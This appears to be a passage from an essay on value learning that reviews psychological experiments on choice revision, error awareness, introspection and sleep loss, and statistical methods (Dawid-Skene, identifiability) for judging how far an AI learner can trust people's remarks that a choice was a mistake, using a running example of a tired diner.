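In the experiments on chosen rules, people don't have to say they made a mistake. When they change a choice, the researchers call the original a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people for their reasons, so their data include statements much closer to the diner's remark.

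In one study, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical investments for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later for a second session. The students faced the same underlying choices in seven formats. For example, one format might show a 50 per cent chance of a further 50 per cent chance, and another a single 25 per cent chance. If a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed both choices on a screen, without stating any axiom, and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students who said that the choices should be the same could then pick which one to keep.

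Students who attended both sessions revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent pairs into consistent ones. Benjamin and colleagues also asked about pairs that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9 per cent of those. So the students weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked about them. They may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, although they rarely gave that as a reason.

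When students revised a choice, they picked a reason from a list. In 46 per cent of revisions they picked "I made a mistake when I first chose." In 38 per cent they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and in 9 per cent they said that some of the options were equally good.

Benjamin and colleagues read both of the first two answers as support for the axioms, since both led people to make their choices consistent. A value learner has to distinguish them, because the first admits a mistake, while the second, taken literally, describes a changed preference, which would mean that the original choice was right when the student made it. If 46 per cent of inconsistent pairs led to a revision, and 46 per cent of revisions came with an admission of error, then students admitted an error in only about one in five inconsistencies. A learner that labelled every revised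 choice as an error would have more than twice as many error labels, and students had explained most of the extra revisions in some other way.

When students kept an inconsistent pair of choices, they said 57 per cent of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. They seem to have persistently resisted one axiom, which requires people to make the same later choice whether or not they have already turned down a safe investment. Students broke it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end, while violations of the six inconsistency axioms overall fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

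The diner could give the same answer as those students. A salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday are inconsistent only if being tired makes no relevant difference. If someone shows her both receipts and asks whether her choices should match, they are asking her to decide whether she made a mistake or her wishes changed.

### What a revised choice is worth as a label

A revised choice is also behaviour, so the objection that remarks are just more behaviour applies to it too. Trusting the second choice over the first requires assuming that people choose better when they see the conflict. This is often plausible. For example, someone who took the lottery with the misleading $16 and then switched had probably misread the options. The assumption is less plausible for someone who has answered dozens of questions and wants to leave.

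The online experiment gives another reason for caution. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36 per cent against 17 per cent). People who scored above average did each about equally often. Those who changed their choices first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret, and speed may reflect a strong preference for the rule. Still, the results don't fit the simple view that careful thought leads people back to the axiom.

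Some revisions may also correct very little. One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. A person who finds two lotteries almost equally good can use a rule to break the tie. The original choice was then hardly worse than the revised one, even though the revision looks the same as one that corrects a serious error.

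The reversed rules help to estimate how often people change their choices because of the procedure itself. If we assume that nobody really wants to follow a reversed rule, anyone who changes a choice to fit one is responding to the procedure. In Bayle and colleagues' replication, the rate of such changes was 7 per cent for the reversed rule and 21 per cent for the axiom, so the procedure could account for up to a third of the corrections made to fit the axiom. In the original laboratory data on the same axiom, it could account for up to about a quarter. In the online test of independence, where both rates were 31 per cent, it could account for all of them.

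These are rough upper limits, because people who accept a reversed rule may be less attentive than others and more willing to change an answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who had accepted both an axiom and its reversal changed their choices in 40 per cent of violations of the axiom and 19 per cent of violations of the reversed rule. The assumption that nobody wants to follow the reversed rules is also normative, though few people would dispute it.

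Even perfectly reliable labels of this kind would miss many errors. Testing choices against an axiom can reveal an error only when the choices conflict, and a biased person can choose consistently. Suppose someone always picks the worst dish, choosing soup over a burger, a burger over salad, and soup over salad. These choices satisfy transitivity, so researchers looking for inconsistencies would find nothing to ask this person about.

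If revising brings people closer to a settled view of what they want, their revised choices should be more stable than their original ones. Benjamin and colleagues compared students' answers in the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, and found that 68.1 per cent of original choices matched, compared with 72.2 per cent of revised choices. The increase was statistically significant, which suggests that the students weren't just making their answers consistent in an arbitrary way. But more than a quarter of their revised choices still differed between sessions. Some of these differences may have arisen because the amounts of money changed for most students. Among those who saw the same amounts both times, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent after revision.

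### Is there a rational self to consult?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the whole search for the preferences behind people's errors. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them when the person acts, and the economist tries to recover them by removing the distortion. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

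Their argument applies even to people who reason well. They imagine a cafeteria customer who has unlimited powers of reasoning, memory and self-control but tends to take whichever dessert is displayed more prominently. This customer may feel more like eating cake when the cake is at the front. Wanting different desserts when the display changes involves no false belief or faulty inference, so correcting errors of reasoning need not produce one preference that holds for every display.

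If a person has no settled preference underneath two conflicting choices, revising one of them is a new decision about something their earlier wants left open, not a discovery of which choice was the error. The tired diner might be an example. Even with no lapses of memory or attention on Tuesday evening, she might still want a burger then and wish on Wednesday that she had eaten salad, and there might be no further fact about which she really wanted.

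The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies, and Benjamin and colleagues agree, that economists can find it useful to attribute a stable preference to someone without believing that it exists inside them. On this view, a purified preference is "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to that person. A value learner could treat R the same way. The statement that the diner wants salad would then be a proposed way to make sense of her choices and concerns, and her remark on Wednesday morning would be evidence that she accepts it.

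Hausman's reply does not need a hidden diner, but it makes the way someone puts the proposal to the actual diner matter more. He also warns that purified preferences are of little use if nobody can learn about them from what people actually do. For some axioms, the experiments seem to provide a way to learn about them. Few people who see that a useless third option has swayed them want to defend the choice, even if many don't bother to change it. For choices like Savage's, people's answers depend on whether they have just read an argument, accepted a rule or seen a reason to break it. A learner that kept only the final answer could not tell whether the diner would affirm a preference however anyone asked, or affirmed it because of how her sister put the question.

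## Do people know when they erred, and why?

The diner claims that the burger was an error and that tiredness caused it. She could be right about one and wrong about the other. In the laboratory, psychologists can test whether people recognize their errors by giving them tasks with a right answer, and whether people know the causes by controlling what influences them.

### Noticing an error

People often notice their own errors without being told. The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes experiments, begun in the 1960s by Patrick Rabbitt and his co-workers, that showed this. People noticed fewer errors when they had seen the material only briefly or when the next item appeared soon after their response, which suggests that they keep processing what they saw after they respond. Rabbitt compared decision-making to a committee that sometimes decides before all the votes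 are in, so that the late votes reveal the mistake.

Newer models of decision-making put the same idea in mathematical form. In *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, the probability that a decision was right falls below one half once the total evidence points against it, so this is a natural point to change one's mind. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients moved a mouse towards one of two targets while the evidence stayed on the screen. They switched targets in about 10 per cent of trials, and the researchers could predict when they switched using a model in which evidence kept building up after the first decision.

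To judge how well people notice their own errors, we need both the hit rate, which is the share of errors they notice, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct responses they call errors. The rates below come from three different tasks. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, people had to look away from a target when it appeared, but sometimes looked at it. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* covers a subtler error, in which the muscles of the wrong hand start to act before the person responds with the correct hand. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) had 21 people choose pictures according to rules, under time pressure.

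| Error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong picture | 69% | About 2% |
| Looking at the target | About 50% | Under 5% |
| Starting to use the wrong hand | 32% | 1.6% |

In all three tasks, people missed many errors but rarely reported one that they hadn't made. In the picture task, the average person made 82 errors and noticed 55 of them. They also mistook about 6 of their 327 correct responses for errors. If a learner had used these reports as error labels, about 90 per cent of the labels would have been correct.

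False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices, 20 of them are errors, and the rates from the picture task still apply. This person will notice about 14 of the errors but will also label about 18 sound choices as errors, so more than half of the error labels will be false.

The hit rates are also probably higher than a learner could expect from ordinary conversation. Niessen and colleagues asked people about every response and gave them points for judging it correctly, which rarely happens in conversation.

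### Slips and wrong methods

The picture task also shows which errors people miss. Four targets stayed on the screen, such as a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird. Two more pictures then appeared above them. If one matched a target in both colour and kind, people had to choose that target. Otherwise, they had to choose the target whose colour and kind appeared in neither new picture.

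Even when there was a match, one of the other targets was always absent in both colour and kind. Someone who overlooked the match could therefore choose the absent target, check it against the second rule and find that it fitted. In a second study with 20 people, this mistake made up 76 per cent of the errors on trials with a match, and people noticed it only 36 per cent of the time. The overall figures imply that they noticed roughly 85 per cent of their other errors on these trials. On trials without a match, they noticed 87 per cent of their errors.

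People catch slips more easily than errors caused by false beliefs because they already know what they meant to do. If a diner means to order salad but says "burger" out of habit, she only has to compare her order with what she intended. If she orders the burger because she wrongly believes it is the lighter meal, her order matches her intention, and she won't find the error until she learns that the burger isn't lighter.

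This would distort a set of labels. Suppose a person makes 100 slips and 100 errors from using the wrong rule, and notices 87 per cent of the slips and 36 per cent of the wrong-rule errors. Slips will make up 71 per cent of the labels, though they are half of the errors. A learner that took the labels as a fair sample would overestimate how often people slip and underestimate how often they use the wrong rule.

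People can also correct an error without noticing it. In the task where people had to look away, their eyes went on to the correct place after 93 per cent of the errors they didn't notice and 64 per cent of those they did. So people's behaviour sometimes reveals an error that they cannot report.

Changing an answer is weaker evidence of an error than reporting one. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, people made a judgement about what they saw, rated their confidence, and then saw a partner's answer before deciding whether to keep their own. Their confidence predicted whether they would change their answer better than the task's difficulty or the correctness of their first answer did. They were also less confident, and more likely to change their answer, when the partner was a machine. So a diner who changes her order after an app prompts her to reconsider may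 only have been unsure of it.

### Naming the cause

People seem to be much worse at identifying what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people usually can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people infer one from their general theories about what causes what. The accuracy of their answer depends on whether the real cause was noticeable and plausible.

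In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the researchers raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to the emotional impact. Yet 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

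Another of the studies tested anchoring, the bias in the earlier example of a bidder who says, "That number threw me." Sixty students estimated how people had behaved in three experiments, and some of the students first learned how one particular person had behaved. This information had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree in all cases. The bidder's remark could therefore be sincere and still be weak evidence of whether the number had affected the bid.

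Even when people correctly say what influenced them, they may just be guessing. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third eventually said that the swinging cord had helped. But Maier had first shown some people a hint he knew was useless, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

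Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. The critics also objected to some of the statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed data from a related study, they found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

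It is also hard to compare one person's report with an effect on a group. In one study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean-moon" doubled the share of students who gave a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. About half of the students who gave these answers would therefore have given them anyway, and were right not to mention the word pairs. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some words, more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as the pairs could have influenced, while for others nobody did. This mismatch is stronger evidence against people's insight than their failure to mention the pairs.

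The diner faces the same difficulty. Suppose she orders the wrong dish on 10 per cent of evenings when she is rested and 30 per cent when she is tired. In 100 tired evenings she will make 30 errors, of which about 10 would have happened anyway. If she blames tiredness for all 30, she will be wrong about those 10, and she cannot tell which they are. This need not mislead a learner that only has to determine whether tiredness makes errors more common. It would mislead one that used her remarks to estimate how many errors she would make if she slept well, because she would still make about 10.

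Her remark also combines something she knows well with something she may be guessing. She is probably the best source on whether she felt tired on Tuesday. But when she says tiredness made her choose the burger, she may only be repeating the common theory that tired people eat badly, which a learner could find elsewhere. To test whether her explanation adds anything to that theory, a designer could tell strangers how she had slept and what she had ordered, and ask them to guess the cause. Her explanation would be more useful than theirs only if it predicted her later orders better.

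### Explaining a choice that somebody else made

The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People spotted the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

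*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar rate, 17 per cent, for a computerised version with participants in Singapore. But the rate varies widely with the people and the materials. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 per cent of adolescents spoke up at once, compared with more than half of the children in a test with toys. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards.

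People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs, and eight times showed each person the one they hadn't chosen. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 84 per cent, and mistook only about 3 per cent of the other trials for swaps. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them explained that they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight admitted giving reasons for photographs they hadn't chosen.

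Knowing about the trick may have helped people identify the swaps afterwards, but Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils during the experiment, before anyone had explained the trick. Pupils widen with surprise, and on average they widened more after a swap, including swaps that people didn't report. This shows that people's eyes responded to the mismatch, but it doesn't prove that people were aware of it, since they can correct an eye movement without knowing it was wrong.

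A second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials. The 23 participants reported 60 per cent of swaps immediately. When asked later, they could identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, compared with 83 per cent for the colour photographs. Noticing a swap without reporting it therefore explains much more of the result for the colour photographs than for the faces.

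For a value learner, it matters less whether people failed to notice the swap or were too polite to mention it. Either way, they gave fluent reasons that could not have caused their choice, because they had chosen the other picture. But the difference does affect the remedy. A direct question may get a better answer if the diner knows that something was wrong but thinks it would be odd to say so. If she didn't notice, it will only produce another plausible story.

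### Do tired people know how impaired they are?

The diner's own explanation can be tested more directly, because sleep researchers can control how long people sleep and measure how well they perform. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues assigned 48 healthy adults either to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks or to stay awake for three nights. Performance steadily declined in the four-hour and six-hour groups, until it was as poor as that of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Ratings of sleepiness in these two groups rose at first and then hardly changed, and didn't clearly differ between them. The participants seemed largely unaware that their performance was still getting worse.

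People notice their impairment better after one long period without sleep than when their sleep is restricted. In *Awareness of sleepiness*, Manousakis, Mann and colleagues kept 18 young adults awake for 40 hours and found that they felt sleepier three hours before their performance fell. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, 30 sleep-deprived drivers' ratings of their own impairment correlated with how badly they drove. By contrast, *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction* reports that people whose sleep was restricted were more impaired than they felt, especially during the biological night, when the body clock promotes sleep.

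The same difference appears when researchers ask about particular errors. Boardman, Cross and colleagues tested 14 people after total sleep deprivation and 27 after restricted sleep (*Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, 2024). People with restricted sleep noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them. The study found no such effect after total deprivation, but the samples were small, so it could have missed a modest one.

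Brain recordings give some reason to take the difference seriously. The error-related negativity is a signal that appears very soon after an error, and the error positivity appears later. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a 2026 review, reports that sleep deprivation often weakens the early signal, while results for the later one vary more. But Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that people can become aware of an error without the early signal, and that awareness is associated with the later one. In Boardman and colleagues' experiments, restricted sleep reduced the later signal but total deprivation didn't, which matches what people reported.

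People can know that sleep loss makes them worse without knowing how badly they did. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 people to a night without sleep or to normal sleep, and gave them five kinds of mental test the next day. After each test, people rated their own performance. About 51 per cent of the ratings from sleepless people were at or above the overall median, compared with 68 per cent from rested people. Sleepless people also did somewhat worse on most of the tests, so as a group they were right to rate themselves lower.

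Individual participants were hardly better than chance at judging how well they had done. The researchers checked whether people who scored above or below the median had also rated themselves on that side of it. Sleep-deprived people placed themselves correctly 55 per cent of the time and rested people 59 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The measure is crude, because participants weren't told to compare themselves with others, and a person could give a high rating for doing well considering the lack of sleep. Still, the result suggests that tired people lower their ratings partly because they expect tiredness to harm their performance, or because the work feels harder, rather than because they can tell how well they did.

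Differences between people make the problem worse. Among drivers who had lost sleep, those whose steering suffered most reported about the same sleepiness as those who coped well. A learner that estimated how far someone's planner had failed from the statement "I was very tired" would underestimate the failure in people vulnerable to sleep loss and overestimate it in people resistant to it.

These findings suggest that the diner's remark is most believable after a single bad night, when she can feel the difference from the day before. What she says is less believable after a year of short nights, when she may feel only a little tired, order burgers most evenings, and say that she just likes burgers. The learner would then have the fewest labels when tiredness caused the most errors, and might conclude that her tastes had changed. However, none of these experiments measured food choices, and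 someone whose reactions have slowed may still know what she wants for dinner.

### Errors that nobody reports, and errors that nobody made

People readily mention tiredness, hurry or distraction, but seldom say that they were biased. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot. In their surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average on various qualities still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading that people tend to rate themselves this way.

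Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly people show this blind spot. The scores were distinct from intelligence and decision-making skill, so a learner can't assume that people who claim to be unbiased are less biased. People with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and benefited less from training against another bias.

Because of the blind spot, labels taken from people's remarks about themselves would include too few of the lasting biases that a value learner most needs to find. A learner trained on remarks about dinners chosen when tired and purchases made in a rush may learn to treat errors as happening only to people in an unusual state. It would then infer that a rested shopper who pays too much after hearing an irrelevant number wants the product enough to justify the price. This weakens the hope that a handful of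 such labels would be enough. Remarks about other people would fill some of the gap, since people see bias in others more easily, but observers don't know what the other person wanted.

Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, leads people to call some sound decisions mistakes as well as to overlook some real mistakes. Suppose that 100 people give up a certain $200 for the earlier gamble, with its 80 per cent chance of $300, and another 100 give it up for a 40 per cent chance of $300. If each dollar is worth about the same to them, only the second group has made an error.

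If everyone judged only by the result, the 20 people who lost the sound gamble and the 60 who lost the bad one would all call their choice a mistake. A quarter of those 80 labels would be false, and the 40 people who won the bad gamble would report no error. People who took the certain $200 would have no bad result to regret unless they found out what the gamble would have paid, so the false labels would all fall on risky choices. The learner would conclude that people dislike risk more than they do. Real judgements are less extreme because people give some weight to the odds, but collecting more remarks would not remove the distortion.

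### Which remarks to believe

A designer could set a different level of trust for each kind of error, as in this summary of what the experiments support.

| Kind of error | "That was a mistake" | "It was because of…" |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as saying "burger" when she meant "salad" | Good evidence | Often a guess |
| A false belief or wrong rule | Rare until she learns the truth, then good | Good once she can compare the belief with the facts |
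| An unnoticed influence, such as position or an anchor | Rare | Poor |
| An error after one sleepless night | Probably about as good as when she is rested | Fair on whether tiredness matters, poor on how much |
| An error after months of short sleep | Less likely, and slower to come | Likely to leave tiredness out |
| A gamble that lost | Poor, unless she judged it before the result | Poor |

The entries for false beliefs that someone has since corrected are an inference from why people miss such errors, not a measured result.

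Every test of noticing depended on the experimenter knowing the right answer. Niessen and colleagues could count a missed error because the green ice cream was correct whatever the participant thought of it. Nobody has a similar answer for the diner's burger, so nobody can calculate her hit rate or false-alarm rate. Applying the laboratory rates to her would mean assuming that people notice errors about what they want in the same way they notice errors about pictures.

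That assumption is easiest to defend for slips, because the diner had an intention when she ordered and the order either matched it or didn't. It is hardest to defend when she meant to order the burger and regretted it later. In laboratory experiments on noticing errors, people find their errors because they get more evidence about a fact that hasn't changed. By Wednesday morning the diner may have more evidence, but her appetite has changed too, and the experiments include no comparable change.

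The diner's memory of what she wanted can at least be checked. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion, although the researchers had recorded the old one. The diner might likewise wake up on Wednesday wanting salad and sincerely remember having wanted it all along. If she had written down what she wanted before ordering on Tuesday, a learner could discover that her memory was wrong, but it would still have to decide whether to respect what she wanted on Tuesday or what she wanted on Wednesday.

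## Can a system learn how far to trust the remarks?

Laboratory rates may not apply to the diner, so a designer might prefer to let the learner estimate how reliable her remarks are. The learner would have to use the remarks themselves and whatever else it can observe about her, because nobody can supply a list of her true errors for comparison.

### One rate, three unknowns

A simple model of the diner as a reporter has three numbers. The error rate, e, is the share of her dinners that are errors. She makes a mistake remark with probability a after an error, and with probability b after a sound choice. The share of dinners that she calls mistakes is then

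ea + (1 − e)b.

The learner observes only this total. Suppose it is 20 per cent. At least four very different diners would produce it:

| e | a | b | Remarks that are true | Errors among the dinners she doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |
| 0 | any | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 94% |

The first diner never apologises for a dinner she wanted. The third never makes a mistake and apologises out of habit. The last gets dinner wrong three times out of four and apologises only for the dinners she got right. Observing more dinners would measure the 20 per cent more precisely but would not show which row is correct. Infinitely many other rows also fit, because any a above 0.2 and any b below 0.2 give the same 20 per cent if e = (0.2 − b)/(a − b).

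Recording how tired she was doesn't help. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example about people who label data that also applies to her. Suppose she calls 35 per cent of her dinners mistakes when she is rested and 65 per cent when she is tired. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, her error rates are 25 and 75 per cent. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, they are 31 and 69 per cent. Her remarks are the same in both cases.

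The last row of the table is the first row with errors and sound choices swapped. The same swap turns any solution (e, a, b) into a counterpart, (1 − e, b, a), that predicts exactly the same remarks. This counterpart resembles the reversed pair (−p, −R), which reproduces a person's behaviour with the opposite wants.

### Adding other signals

Doctors have a similar problem when several of them record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in this situation. The algorithm starts with a guess about the true answers, estimates everyone's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats. This works because observers tracking the same truth tend to agree, and the pattern of agreement contains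 information that no single observer's answers contain.

For the diner, the observers could be three signs of the same error: she hesitates before ordering, remarks on the error the next morning, or revises her choice when someone shows it to her again. The model assumes that these signs are independent given whether the dinner was an error. This means, for example, that among her errors, she is no more likely to remark on the ones she hesitated over than on the others.

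Two signs are not enough to establish how far to trust the remarks. In another of Hanada and Futami's examples, adapted here, the diner errs half the time. She both hesitates and later remarks on 31 per cent of her dinners, does neither on 31 per cent, only hesitates on 19 per cent, and only remarks on 19 per cent. Her remarks may be an excellent sign of error, made after 90 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of sound choices, while her hesitation is a poor one, occurring with 65 per cent of errors and 35 per cent of sound choices. Or the figures may be swapped, so that hesitation is the excellent sign and remarks the poor one. Both cases produce the same four percentages, as does a continuous range of cases between them.

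With three signs the unknowns can be worked out. Write d for the gap a − b of each sign, with r, h and v standing for remarks, hesitation and revision. The covariance of two signs measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Under the model, the covariance of remarks and hesitation is

C(r, h) = e(1 − e) · d(r) · d(h),

and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. There is also a three-way version, T, which is the average over all dinners of the three signs' deviations from their own averages, multiplied together:

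T = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) · d(r) · d(h) · d(v).

Squaring T and dividing it by the product of the three covariances cancels all the gaps:

T² / [C(r, h) · C(r, v) · C(h, v)] = (1 − 2e)² / [e(1 − e)].

Suppose the diner errs at 20 per cent of her dinners. She remarks on 60 per cent of her errors and 10 per cent of her sound choices. The corresponding rates are 70 and 30 per cent for hesitating, and 50 and 10 per cent for revising. The learner doesn't know these rates, but it can measure covariances of 0.032, 0.032 and 0.0256, and a T of 0.00768. The ratio is 2.25, so e must be 0.2 or 0.8. The gap for remarks is then 0.5 in size. Since she remarks on 20 per cent of dinners overall, (e, a, b) is either (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) or (0.8, 0.1, 0.6).

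The learner can discard the twin if it assumes that remarks beat chance, meaning that a is greater than b. It needs this assumption for only one of the signs, because it can then work out the direction of the others from the data. The assumption is weak, because remarks can beat chance even when most of them are false. For example, if the diner errs at one dinner in ten and remarks on 30 per cent of her errors and 10 per cent of her sound choices, then three quarters of her remarks are false. The assumption is still normative, because the twin predicts everything she does equally well, so the data cannot rule it out.

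Dawid and Skene offered their algorithm before anyone understood when its answer would be unique, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Allman, Matias and Rhodes later gave a general condition in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2009). If each item belongs to one of r hidden classes, then 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no signals, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough to recover the rates, though not which class is which. Three signals are enough for two classes, and five are enough for three, such as sound choices, slips and false beliefs. The result holds "generically", which means that exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare among all possible sets of rates. One exception is a signal that is equally common after errors and sound choices, because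 it can't help tell them apart. The designer must also know the number of classes beforehand.

All this assumes the learner has unlimited data, but the diner provides only one dinner a day. With the figures above, a year of dinners would leave T uncertain by about two thirds of its value, and that uncertainty alone could easily move the estimated error rate to anywhere between 11 and 38 per cent. Pooling dinners from many people would help only if those people all had the same rates.

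The method works well when data are plentiful and its assumptions hold. Hanada and Futami adjusted the probabilities produced by systems that predict outcomes such as a person's income, using labels from simulated annotators who made independent errors. On the income data, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies was initially 6.6 percentage points. Treating the noisy labels as true raised it to 9.2, while correcting for the annotators' estimated error rates lowered it to 0.8. In a test with real people, who had classified photographs as animals or vehicles, treating their labels as true again made the predictions worse, and the correction improved them. The researchers could measure these effects only because the photographs came with reference labels.

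### Are the signs independent enough?

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model and says it simplifies reality, though the model has proved very useful. Independence is most plausible when strangers label pictures separately, but remarks, hesitation and revision all come from one person and have obvious common causes.

One is how close the decision was. People hesitate when two dishes appeal to them almost equally. They are also more willing to change an answer they felt unsure of, and may well wonder aloud the next day whether they chose correctly. Suppose that 40 per cent of the diner's decisions are close, and that all three signs depend only on closeness. The learner will divide her dinners neatly into two classes, estimate the rates for each sign, and report an error rate of 40 per cent, even if she never made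 an error. The dinners it marks as errors will also be those where an error would matter least, because the dishes were nearly equal in value.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) examines models in which groups of signals respond directly to a hidden intermediate variable and only indirectly to the truth. It notes that such models are in general not identifiable. If all of the diner's signs depend on her errors only through a single intermediate variable, such as closeness or embarrassment, no statistic calculated from the signs can show how well that variable matches her errors.

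If the diner's wish changed and the burger was not an error, she may still hesitate on Tuesday because she foresees disowning it, and she may revise her choice if someone asks her at breakfast. All three signs would then cluster on the burgers she eats when tired, just as they would if the burgers were errors. The model treats the clustering as evidence of error because it has no other variable that could explain it.

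Armstrong interprets similar signs differently. His *resolving human values completely and adequately* (2018) describes a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The person sometimes indulges, feels sad about gaining weight and ashamed of lacking discipline, and takes steps in advance to avoid bacon. Armstrong writes that a system with the right normative assumptions can conclude from these signs that both wishes are real. He then weighs the wishes against each other and doesn't label eating bacon an error.

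Comparing tired evenings with rested ones might reduce the number of signals needed. Hanada and Futami show that two are enough if the items fall into two groups with different error rates and each signal's a and b are the same in both groups. The second condition is doubtful for the diner, since people who are short of sleep notice fewer of their errors. It also rules out in advance the changing-wish account, in which she never errs and remarks are more frequent after tired evenings because b is higher then. The data can't correct a learner that makes this assumption, because all six measured quantities are needed to determine the six unknowns and none are left to test it.

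A designer could look for signs with less in common, such as a note the diner wrote before going out, or her sister's opinion. These would have some separate causes. But the designer would have to judge how separate those causes are, and what all the signs are evidence of.

### Statements about statements

The learner would not need these statistics if someone told it which remarks were true. Armstrong considers training a system on a labelled database of lies and partial truths, but objects in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Someone who misleads others about their values can also mislead them about whether they were being honest. Having different people do the labelling means using one group's biases to assess another's.

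Suppose, in the reporter model, that the diner's sister goes through the remarks and accepts 80 per cent of them as true. She could reach that figure if 75 per cent were true and she accepted 90 per cent of the true ones and half of the false ones. She could also reach it if all the remarks were true and she wrongly rejected 20 per cent of them, or if all were false and she wrongly accepted 80 per cent. The learner again has one observed rate and three unknowns: the share of remarks that are true, the rate at which she accepts true ones, and the rate at which she accepts false ones. A third person could check her judgements, but the learner would then need to know how reliable that person was.

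One of Armstrong's responses, suggested in *Normative assumptions: regret*, is to ask people when regret is genuine. The learner would still have to trust their answers, but that trust may be better placed. The diner has a motive to apologise to her sister for a particular burger, but much less motive to mislead anyone about whether people in general mean such apologies. A general answer also applies to many remarks. If people say that apologies to a disapproving relative are often insincere, the learner can lower its trust in all such apologies, though a mistake in the general answer would also affect all of them.

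The same post mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Such signs might be harder to fake than a statement. To find them, though, researchers would have to compare cases of genuine and false regret, and they would most likely have to tell the two apart by asking people.

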